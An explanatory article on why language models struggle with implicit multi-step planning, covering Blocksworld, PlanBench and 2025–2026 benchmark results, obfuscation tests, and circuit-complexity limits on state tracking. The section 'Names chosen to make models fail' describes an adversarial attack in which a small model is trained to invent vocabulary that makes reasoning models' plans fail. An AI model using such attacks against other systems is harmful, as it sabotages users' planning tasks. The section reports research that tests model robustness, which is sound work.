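# Why next-token language models struggle with implicit multi-step planning

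## Planning, next-token prediction and what "implicit" means

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. Each action must be possible when it is taken, which depends on the actions before it. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, and for several years they were bad at planning. Their plans read well but failed, sometimes at the first step and sometimes later. The best models of 2026 do far better, usually after writing out long reasoning first. Without that written reasoning, they still struggle with more than a few dependent steps. Researchers disagree about how much of this difficulty comes from the training and how much from the design of the network.

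### What counts as a plan

The simplest formal version of the problem is classical planning. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) restricts it to a world that is fully observable (the planner has every relevant fact), deterministic (each action has exactly one outcome) and static (nothing changes unless the planner acts). Real deliveries and kitchens are messier, but these restrictions make it possible to determine exactly whether a plan is correct.

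A state is the set of facts that hold at a given point. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *ACPBench*, a collection of test questions about planning, write an action *a* as three sets: its preconditions pre(*a*), the facts it adds, add(*a*), and the facts it deletes, del(*a*). The action is possible in state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and carrying it out produces the next state *t*:

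*t* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

An action removes the facts it makes false from the state, adds the facts it makes true, and leaves the rest unchanged. The goal is also a set of facts. A valid plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is reached and the final state contains the goal. Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and programs called classical planners search for plans directly from the PDDL description, without a language model.

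This is much stricter than the everyday sense of the word. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan et al., 2023) splits planning into knowing which actions exist and what they do, and arranging them so that they don't interfere with one another. Writing a wedding plan mostly requires the knowledge, and readers forgive gaps in the plan. Language models have plenty of that kind of knowledge, so the debate is about whether they can arrange the actions.

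### A small example with blocks

The standard toy problem is Blocksworld. Blocks sit on a table or on one another, and a single hand moves them one at a time. A block is "clear" if nothing sits on it and the hand isn't holding it. There are four actions, of which "unstack" looks like this in full:

- **Action:** unstack *x* from *y*
- **Preconditions:** *x* is on *y*; *x* is clear; the hand is empty
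- **Makes true:** the hand holds *x*; *y* is clear
- **Makes false:** *x* is on *y*; *x* is clear; the hand is empty

"Put down" moves the block in the hand to the table and leaves it clear. "Pick up" lifts a clear block from the table into the hand, which must be empty. "Stack" places the block in the hand on top of a clear block, which is then no longer clear.

One of the problems Valmeekam and colleagues used has four blocks. A is on B, D is on C, and the goal is to have C on A, which can be done in four steps.

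| Step | Action | Preconditions to check | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | A on B, D on C; B and C on the table; A and D clear; hand empty |
| 1 | Unstack D from C | D on C, D clear, hand empty | A on B; B and C on the table; A and C clear; hand holds D |
| 2 | Put down D | Hand holds D | A on B; B, C and D on the table; A, C and D clear; hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up C | C clear, C on the table, hand empty | A on B; B and D on the table; A and D clear; hand holds C |
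| 4 | Stack C on A | Hand holds C, A clear | C on A, A on B; B and D on the table; C and D clear; hand empty |

Each step's preconditions hold when the plan reaches that step, and the last state contains the goal. Swapping steps 2 and 3 makes the plan invalid, even though the four actions are the same, because the hand still holds D when it has to pick up C.

GPT-4 got this problem wrong in 2023, when Valmeekam and colleagues showed it one solved example and asked for the plan alone. Its plan was to unstack A from B, put down A, pick up C and stack C on A. Step 3 is impossible because D is still on C, although the verbs are correct and in the right order, and the last two steps match the correct plan. The researchers also reworded the problem, using "feast" for unstack, "attack" for pick up and so on, and GPT-4 gave the same faulty plan in the new words.

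### Four jobs inside one task

Producing that short plan takes several kinds of work, and a model can manage some of them while failing at others.

Tracking the state only requires applying the update formula correctly. After step 2, D is on the table and the hand is empty.

Choosing to move D first requires looking ahead. The goal mentions only C and A, and the reason to move D is that C must be clear two steps later. GPT-4's opening move shows no such lookahead. It lifts A off B, which achieves nothing because A was already clear.

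Planning also requires putting steps that depend on one another in the right order. In another of the 2023 problems, a yellow block sat on a red one, the red on an orange one and the orange on a blue one. The goal was red on yellow and yellow on blue. On its fourth attempt, GPT-4 took the tower apart correctly, but then put red on yellow before trying to pick up yellow from under it. The plan included all the necessary actions and would have worked if GPT-4 had moved yellow before red.

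*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) defines verification as going through a plan's actions in order, confirming that each action's preconditions are met, and then checking that the final state satisfies the goal. A program called VAL does this automatically. It is a sound verifier, meaning that it never accepts an invalid plan. For the tower, it reported that the yellow block was not clear at step nine.

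These jobs differ greatly in difficulty. Working out which actions are possible now, or what one action changes, takes a simple pass over the facts. Kokel and colleagues point out that deciding whether some fact can ever become true is PSPACE-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Blocksworld is easier, because putting every block on the table and building upwards from the bottom always works. A single score for "planning" can hide which job went wrong, so *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) has separate tests for generating a plan, verifying one and predicting the result of carrying it out.

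### How a language model produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) sets out how they work in pseudocode. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are common words and fragments of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

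In each layer, an attention mechanism computes a "query" for every position and compares it with a "key" for that position and each earlier one. It uses the match scores to form a weighted average of the information stored at those positions, so information can flow only from earlier tokens to later ones. A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

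A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one next-token distribution. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Designers fix the number of layers before training, so each forward pass uses the same number for a hard question as for an easy one, which matters a lot for state tracking.

Next-token prediction trains the network to give high probability to each token of a text given the tokens before it. For a text *x* of ℓ tokens, and a network whose adjustable numbers are θ, the quantity to minimise is

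loss(θ) = −∑ log *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>t+1</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>t</sub>), summed over *t* = 1, …, ℓ−1

A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula doesn't include preconditions or goals. If the text is a plan, predicting its tokens well lowers the loss, however the model does it.

During training, the tokens *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>t</sub> always come from the real text, regardless of what the model would have written. This is called teacher forcing. Suppose the training text is the correct plan above. When the model predicts step 3, its input already contains "unstack D from C, put down D", even if it would have started with A on its own. Once D is out of the way, picking up C is easy to guess.

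When the model generates text, it is not given the correct preceding tokens. It draws a token from its distribution, appends it to the input and runs again, so a wrong first step becomes part of the input for every later step. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) observed in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that early mistakes can lead a network into situations it never encountered in training, where it quickly makes more mistakes. Their remedy, designed for recurrent networks, an older kind, was to replace the true token with the network's own guess at random during training.

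Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that people conflate two failures. In the first, a model has learned to predict good plans but makes an error while writing one out, which a checker that backtracks after errors could correct. In the second, teacher forcing has kept the model from learning to predict good plans at all, so a checker can't help.

They also counter the popular argument that a system choosing one token at a time cannot, by definition, plan. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Any distribution over texts, including one that contains only perfect plans, therefore has an exact next-token predictor. The chain rule does not establish whether training finds that predictor, or whether one forward pass can perform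 the computation it needs.

### What a model may write

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call planning implicit if the model represents what is coming in its hidden activations, and explicit if the plan appears in the output. Implicit planning is also called latent planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, add a causal test. The hidden representation must cause the later word and also shape the words that lead up to it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model passes if an internal representation of "accountant" makes it write "an" instead of "a". They don't count it as planning if future outputs can merely be predicted from the activations, since this is also possible for a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 without planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise separates information that a researcher can detect in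 the activations from information that drives the output.

These definitions come from work on single words and rhymes, where the model has one target and adjusts the words before it. Blocksworld requires a sequence of states, each of which depends on the one before. Maar and colleagues found implicit planning of rhymes in models with only a billion parameters, but that isn't evidence that such models could clear block D off block C.

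How much of the planning has to stay hidden depends on what the experimenter lets the model write. The strictest test requires the answer in one forward pass. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used star-shaped graphs, with several branches of equal length leaving a centre. They gave the model the end point of one branch and asked only for the first node on the path from the centre. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the whole route internally. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the researchers switched off written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also tests models without written reasoning, across 43 benchmarks, and compares their performance with the time people need for the same tasks.

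A less strict test lets the model write the plan directly, as GPT-4 did with the four blocks. The model gets a forward pass for every token and can read the actions it has already chosen. But it doesn't write down the states between those actions, and any lookahead used to choose the first action has to happen before the model has written any steps.

The model may also reason in writing before it answers. This text is called chain of thought, and the model can read it back as it continues. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write out the current state, the action, why the action was possible and the resulting state at every step, but this hardly improved its plans. Developers train reasoning models to produce a much longer chain of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*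 (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on one problem.

Finally, the model may use tools. It can send its plan to VAL and revise it using the error report, or give a rough draft to a classical planner to repair. Any success is then due to the model and the tool together. Valmeekam and colleagues warn that the same applies when a person keeps pointing out flaws until the plan works. They compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people nearby.

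Planning within a single forward pass is fully implicit, while writing out a plan directly is only partly so. Many disputes about whether language models can plan come from mixing up these conditions. Maar and colleagues cite an argument by the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati and others that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot be doing principled reasoning. This argument is strong when the model answers in one pass, but much weaker when it can write tens of thousands of tokens first, because total computation grows with the number of tokens.

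The same confusion affects comparisons over time. GPT-4 failed at most Blocksworld problems in 2023, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more competition problems than the best classical planner that Corrêa and colleagues tested. But the later model was allowed to reason at length, so we can't tell from these two results how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from more written reasoning. Xu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the task fixed. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 beat chance on their graphs only up to seven steps of lookahead. Models that they trained to write out the route backwards from the target solved graphs needing twenty steps, the most they tried, after 20 training updates.

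## How well models produce whole plans, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, language models went from failing at puzzles with four blocks to matching the best classical planners. Most of the improvement came after late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models.

### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench in 2022 because most claims about planning in language models were based on everyday tasks, for which a model may repeat steps from similar texts in its training data. PlanBench uses the kinds of problems found in the International Planning Competition, a contest for classical planners, and software can check every answer. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, and each can be solved in 16 steps or fewer.

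Blocksworld appears in many textbooks, so models have probably seen it in training. PlanBench therefore includes an obfuscated version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but replaces the names with unrelated words. GPT-4 was tested on this version in 2023, with words such as "feast" and "attack". Both versions are equally easy for a classical planner, because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

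When asked for only the plan, GPT-4 failed most of the ordinary problems. The early models solved almost none of the obfuscated ones, and some solved none.

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues tested it a month later in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*. o1, which generates a long chain of thought before each answer, did much better than its predecessors on standard Blocksworld, but its success rate fell when problems required longer plans or used obfuscated names.

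### Where plans broke down in 2025

A success rate doesn't show whether a failed plan was nearly right. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) measured how many actions of each plan could be carried out before the first impossible one. Between March and July 2025 they ran 14 models on PlanBench's Blocksworld and on Logistics, a delivery domain. They used four kinds of prompt: three in plain English (with no example, with one example, or with instructions to track the state) and one in PDDL with one example. On average, only the first 2.65 actions of a plan could be carried out, while a classical planner's plans averaged 8.4 actions.

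That average combines very different models, as the Blocksworld results show.

| Model | Valid plans | Opening actions that could be carried out (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 1% | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (1.5B) | 2% | 0.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 3% | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 3% | 1.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 5% | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 1.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.78 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 26% | 2.18 |
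| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27% | 2.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 2.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 2.51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 4.15 |
| o3-mini | 79% | 4.15 |
| o4-mini | 94% | 4.79 |

The figure of 4.79 for o4-mini mostly reflects the length of its plans rather than failures at the fifth step, since 94% of them were valid. Among the weaker models, more than half the plans failed at the first action. The stronger models' plans tended to be either fully executable or wrong from the start.

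In one of the failures, Qwen 2.5 Coder's plan began by lifting A off C, although A wasn't on C. The correct plan began by lifting B off C and putting it on the table. Swapping A and B throughout the model's eight-step plan gives all six actions of the correct solution in the right order, with two unnecessary ones among them. Armony and colleagues take such cases as a sign that models adapt examples they have seen without working out what the rules allow, and conclude that the plans show no clear evidence of reasoning.

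This conclusion is reasonable for the small models but much harder to accept for o4-mini. The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro also looks odd, because it produced valid plans for only 31% of these small problems but solved 28 of 45 much larger Blocksworld problems in tests by Corrêa and colleagues. Since it did better on the larger problems, the difference probably comes from the set-up, such as the prompt, the amount of reasoning allowed or the software that converted answers into PDDL.

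### 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues ran the most demanding comparison with classical planners. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, so that models couldn't have seen the exact problems in training. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some needed more than 1,000 steps.

Each model received the PDDL description, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The reasoning models could generate written reasoning before answering. VAL then checked each plan. The three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

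Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, while DecStar solved 227 and LAMA 204. Gemini 3 Pro solved 233, GPT-5 205, Gemini 2.5 Pro 161 and DeepSeek-R1 157. GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 none.

The release dates suggest that written reasoning matters more than model age in explaining the GPT scores, which Corrêa and colleagues present as progress across generations. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, four months before GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1 first came out three months before GPT-4.1 and solved almost eight times as many tasks. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, and the prompt asked for the plan alone, whereas R1 and GPT-5 write a long chain of thought by default. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning problems probably explains its large improvement.

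Scores also vary widely between domains, which the totals don't show. In the table below, the planner column gives the score of the best of the three planners in each domain, and "obfuscated" means that random strings replaced all the names. Each score is out of 45.

| Domain | What the plan must do | Best planner | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
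| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 31 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a floor in a pattern with several robots | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Coordinate planetary rovers that collect samples and send data | 34 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
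| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked squares | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 38 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total** | | **253** | **205** | **152** | **245** | **231** |

Running all three planners would solve at least 253 tasks, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model leads Scorpion Maidu by only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each task, so "rivals" is a fairer description than "beats".

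Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in domains with repetitive plans, such as Childsnack and Spanner. In Blocksworld it often put every block on the table first, a simple method that requires little lookahead. It trailed LAMA most in Rovers, solving fewer than half as many tasks. In Sokoban, boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one bad push can make the goal unreachable. In Miconic, finding a plan is easy because a lift can carry passengers one at a time. The difficulty is probably plan length, since some tasks have hundreds of passengers and LAMA's longest plan had 1,438 steps.

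Still, the models produced some very long plans without a mistake. Several exceeded 200 steps, and GPT-5 found a valid Miconic plan with 1,729.

Language models need far more computing resources than classical planners. The planners run on one processor core and typically solve a task in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners, even when both solve the same number of tasks.

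### What obfuscation tests

A PDDL problem doesn't need meaningful names. If a random string replaces the action name "unstack", the action's preconditions and effects still define exactly what it does. Any fall in a model's score after this change must therefore come from how the model handles the names.

The usual interpretation is that models rely on familiar words. In ordinary text, "pick up" tends to come before "holding", so a model can write a plausible sequence without applying the rules. But obfuscation also makes the problem harder to read, because random strings are easy to confuse and the model has to keep looking up what each one means. A model that can plan might therefore still make mistakes on an obfuscated problem.

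Both effects could explain why the drop is so uneven. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of its solved tasks and GPT-5 lost 26%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%. GPT-4.1 went from solving 20 tasks to solving none. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks, as one would expect if it could do the extra reading but only with more effort. Dependence on names varied greatly between models and was small in Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest one tested.

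In its visible reasoning, Gemini consistently identified the disguised domain when it was Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban or Transport, but never when it was one of the other four. It recognised Sokoban, for example, from a grid with things to push. In the recognised domains, the model could have used strategies it had learned in training, so those results aren't a pure test of reasoning from rules.

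Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell by seven tasks in each group after obfuscation, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the unrecognised ones. If recognition were the main reason for the high score, the total should have fallen more in the unrecognised domains. In Transport, the model solved four more tasks after obfuscation than before, which also indicates how much scores can vary by chance.

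This is good evidence that recall is not the whole explanation, but it depends on the visible reasoning being complete. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Gemini's public interface provides only a summary of what the model writes. Gemini may have recognised Rovers or Miconic without the summary showing it.

### Names chosen to make models fail

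Some names disrupt planning more than random strings do. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, to invent names that would make plans from a stronger model, a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, fail. DeepSeek attempted a plan for each set of names, and Llama earned a reward mainly when the plan was wrong. A symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution.

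Obadinma and Zhu then tried the names on DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025. They used PlanBench's Blocksworld and two simple grid tasks. In one grid task, an agent has to reach a given object, and in the other it has to fetch a key and unlock a door. These are the success rates when the models received only the task description, with no example or feedback.

| Task and model | Original names | Random English words | Optimised names |
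|---|---|---|---|
| Reach object, DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Reach object, o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Unlock door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock door, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

Replacing the original names with random English words cut R1's Blocksworld score from 89% to 56%. Those words are about as easy to read as the original names, so garbled text can't explain the whole effect of renaming. Obadinma and Zhu also report that long inputs and high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, weren't the main causes.

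The optimised names sharply reduced performance on the door task, but for o4-mini on Blocksworld they were hardly worse than random words. Feedback from a verifier helped R1 considerably, and with up to three attempts it solved 76% of the Blocksworld problems with optimised names. A pipeline in which R1 wrote code for a formal solver fared much worse on the door task, where the optimised names cut its score from 98% to 3%, presumably because R1 still had to interpret the names before the solver could help.

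In their most informative experiment, the researchers asked R1 to guess the ordinary meaning of each disguised name from the task description, without asking for a plan. R1 guessed most of them correctly, even in the vocabularies where its planning had failed. When the researchers rewrote the tasks with R1's own translations, its success rate was high again. The translations were somewhat less accurate for o4-mini and for Blocksworld, but still mostly right.

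So the models could work out what the names meant, but they often failed to do so while planning. Neither interpretation of obfuscation fully explains this. The models' ability to translate the names counts against the idea that the text was too hard to read, but a model that planned from the rules alone would not have needed the translation. The most likely explanation is that familiar names make planning easier, and that these models didn't reliably do the extra work without them.

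R1's reasoning gives this some support. On the object task, it used self-correcting words such as "wait" about 34 times per answer when the optimised names hadn't hurt its performance, and about four times when they had. GPT-4.1 mini, as a judge, rated the reasoning incomplete or poorly justified in 80% of the cases where the names had hurt performance and in none of the others. Obadinma and Zhu sorted the cases by whether the plans failed, so the comparison can't establish whether less checking caused the failures or merely accompanied them.

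An attack that searches for misleading names measures a worst case, because few real tasks will have names optimised to mislead, although an attacker could supply them. Obadinma and Zhu also did not report tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that handled random strings best.

### Whether the plans are short

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. They wrote that classical planners keep a decisive advantage at finding optimal plans, meaning the shortest possible ones. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld. The model received the PDDL rules and one solved example and could reason in writing.

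They designed most of the problems so that a simple formula gives the length of the shortest plan. Each block that must end up in the goal tower starts in a separate stack. If *T* is the set of these target blocks and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of *b*, the shortest plan has

*C* = ∑ 2 · depth(*b*) + 2(|*T*| − 1) actions, summed over all *b* in *T*

Each obstructing block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down. Every target block except the bottom one takes two more, one to pick it up and one to stack it. In the smallest mixed problem, block 3 had to go on block 16. Seven blocks covered block 3 and three covered block 16, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

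Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on a series of problems with increasing numbers of targets. The model solved about 58% of the problems but found a shortest plan for only 21% of all the problems, so well under half of its valid plans were optimal. When they put two targets in each stack, so that the stacks were no longer independent, the success rate stayed at about 58%. But the model found an optimal plan for only 10% of the problems, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35% too long. These results are weaker than their claim that the model follows the optimal length with "near-perfect precision", including on problems with more than 100 target blocks.

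The comparison with classical planners is also weak. Bohnet and colleagues gave the planners 60 seconds, while Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. A planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems in that time limit of 60 seconds. But the formula shows that most of these problems break into separate parts, which a short special-purpose program could solve optimally. Gemini 3 Pro did find that decomposition, but the result doesn't overturn classical planners' general advantage in optimal planning.

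Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the optimal plan in every series of the experiment. The summaries of its reasoning list the blocks above each target and then remove them one by one. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model mostly simulates the plan in writing. When they restated the problems in unfamiliar terms, as operations on an abstract graph with no mention of blocks, the model still found optimal plans, although it began to fail intermittently at around 90 targets.

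### How quickly results expire

On their own, the 2023 papers on planning now give a badly outdated picture. Queen and Zou (2026) found in *The shelf life of LLM findings* that this is common in research on language models. They repeated 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, using the same set-up for each model, and fitted a trend to see how much of the original effect remained.

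By September 2026, 44% of the findings had expired, meaning the fitted effect was a fifth or less of its original size. Another 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger. Most had weakened or expired within 15 months of publication. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired.

New papers can also be out of date. In a blog post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) cites an April 2026 journal article that compared students with "generative AI" but tested only GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Obadinma and Zhu's paper appeared in November 2026, but its main results come from models released in the first half of 2025. Those results show that reasoning models of that period were fragile, though current ones may be less so.

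Most of the findings that no longer hold for newer models concerned mistakes such as miscounting letters or inventing citations. Queen and Zou found that some limits they call structural had weakened but not disappeared. One example is trouble with two-hop questions, which require a model to combine two facts.

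## Why a fixed number of layers limits state tracking

Two-hop questions may be hard because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which more training cannot change. Theorists have used this limit to prove that no transformer can do certain simple kinds of state tracking in a single forward pass. The proof relies on an unproven assumption and applies to inputs of unlimited length, so it explains only some of the failures of real models.

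### Five cups

Five cups stand in a row in the order ABCDE, and someone repeatedly swaps two of them. Swapping positions 1 and 3 gives CBADE, swapping 3 and 5 then gives CBEDA, and swapping 2 and 4 gives CDEBA. The order of the swaps matters, because if the first two were reversed, cup A would end up in position 3 instead of position 5.

Each rearrangement is a permutation. Five objects have 120 permutations, which form a group called S₅. Carrying out several permutations in a row has the same effect as a single permutation, called their product. The S₅ word problem is to find the product of a sequence of permutations, which gives the final order of the cups.

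*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) finds that many ordinary problems contain the cup problem, such as following a story in which five people trade coins or a Python program that swaps values in a list. The paper also translates permutations into chess moves, written as the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, so any program that could always determine the final board could also solve the cup problem.

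A person follows the cups by updating one arrangement after every swap. Each layer of a transformer processes all positions at once, and the model can build on a layer's result only in later layers. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model can't process a long series of swaps one by one and has to combine many of them at the same time.

One method is to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs. The product of swaps 1 and 2 doesn't depend on earlier swaps, so the network can compute it at the same time as the product of swaps 3 and 4. The next round combines those products. Eight swaps take three rounds, about a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty. The number of rounds for *n* swaps is about log₂ *n*, which grows slowly but without limit.

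Some tracking problems have a quicker solution. If a light starts off, it is on after a series of flips only when the number of flips is odd, so a network can just count them. Tracking four cups also has a shortcut. The order of the swaps matters, but the problem splits into three counting problems that a network can solve one after another. Groups that split completely in this way are called solvable. The group for five cups is not solvable. Counting the swaps shows whether their number is odd or even, but the 60 even permutations that remain form a group, called A₅, that does not split any further.

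### Two classes of circuit

Theorists make "a fixed number of rounds" precise using circuits, which are networks of logic gates. Each input length *n* has its own circuit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth is the same for every *n* and whose size grows at most polynomially with *n*. The gates may have any number of inputs, and they include threshold gates, which make counting easy because they output 1 if at least *k* of their inputs are 1.

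The depth of an NC¹ circuit may grow in proportion to log *n*, but each gate takes only a small, fixed number of inputs. A circuit of such gates can do the work of a threshold gate in logarithmic depth, so every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most theorists believe NC¹ is larger.

The cup problem is in NC¹, because combining two permutations takes a circuit of fixed size and the neighbours method needs about log *n* rounds. David Barrington proved in 1989 that, conversely, every problem in NC¹ can be turned into a cup game.

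His construction represents "true" by a move that sends all five cups round a cycle, and "false" by leaving them alone. It computes "*x* and *y*" by carrying out *p*, the move for *x*, then *q*, the move for *y*, then undoing *p*, then undoing *q*. If either statement is false, its move does nothing, and the other move is cancelled when it is undone. If both are true and the two cycles are well chosen, the four steps leave the cups in a new five-cup cycle, which again means "true". One extra fixed move turns a statement into its negation.

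Each level of nesting in a formula multiplies the number of moves by about four. Since NC¹ circuits have logarithmic depth, the complete game has only polynomially many moves. With four cups or fewer, repeating the construction eventually makes all the moves cancel. *Topology inside NC¹* (Allender, Pochuev and colleagues, 2026) uses an especially simple form of the game, in which each instruction reads one input bit and either makes a particular swap or does nothing.

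The S₅ word problem is therefore complete for NC¹, meaning it is in NC¹ and very shallow circuits can translate every other NC¹ problem into it. If TC⁰ circuits could solve the cup problem, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

### From circuits to transformers

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal connected this to language models in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). A transformer layer mostly multiplies numbers and adds them up across positions, and threshold circuits can add *n* numbers in constant depth. Each layer therefore corresponds to a constant-depth circuit. A fixed number of these circuits stacked together still has constant depth, so any problem a transformer can decide in one pass is in TC⁰.

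Merrill and Sabharwal's result assumes that each number inside the network has at most a constant times log *n* bits. They let the precision grow with the input because a model with a fixed number of bits per number couldn't spread its attention evenly over all the tokens of a long enough input.

The whole argument is short:

1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering in one pass, can solve only problems in TC⁰.
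2. The S₅ word problem is complete for NC¹.
3. If such a transformer could track five cups through sequences of every length, TC⁰ would equal NC¹.
4. So if the classes differ, there is no such transformer, whatever its training data.

This result leaves open the possibility that a model fails only on a few unusual sequences. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) largely rules this out by bounding the success rate on random sequences from A₅, under a slightly stronger form of the assumption. A standard argument shows that random sequences are no easier than specially chosen ones. Inserting a random permutation and its inverse between each pair of neighbouring permutations, then merging each inserted permutation with the original one next to it, makes the sequence look random without changing its product. A circuit that was right on most random sequences could therefore be used to solve any particular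 sequence by randomizing it many times in this way and taking the most common answer.

### The assumption in December 2026

AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory during 2026, but apparently not whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (November 2026) still treats the difference as a conjecture. None of the titles under theoretical computer science in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a large batch of AI-written mathematics that OpenAI released in October, mentions a separation of the two classes.

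The closest major result is VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November. It concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that such circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

Experts disagree about how soon such techniques will arrive. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture of this kind, now felt close. A week later, in December, Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there are still no good approaches to P versus NP. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not necessarily help here, because P could differ from NP while TC⁰ equalled NC¹.

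Mathematicians have proved little about shallow circuits. Allender and colleagues point out that no one knows whether constant-depth circuits with gates that count modulo a composite number, such as 6, can solve every problem solvable in exponential time. The class of these circuits lies inside TC⁰.

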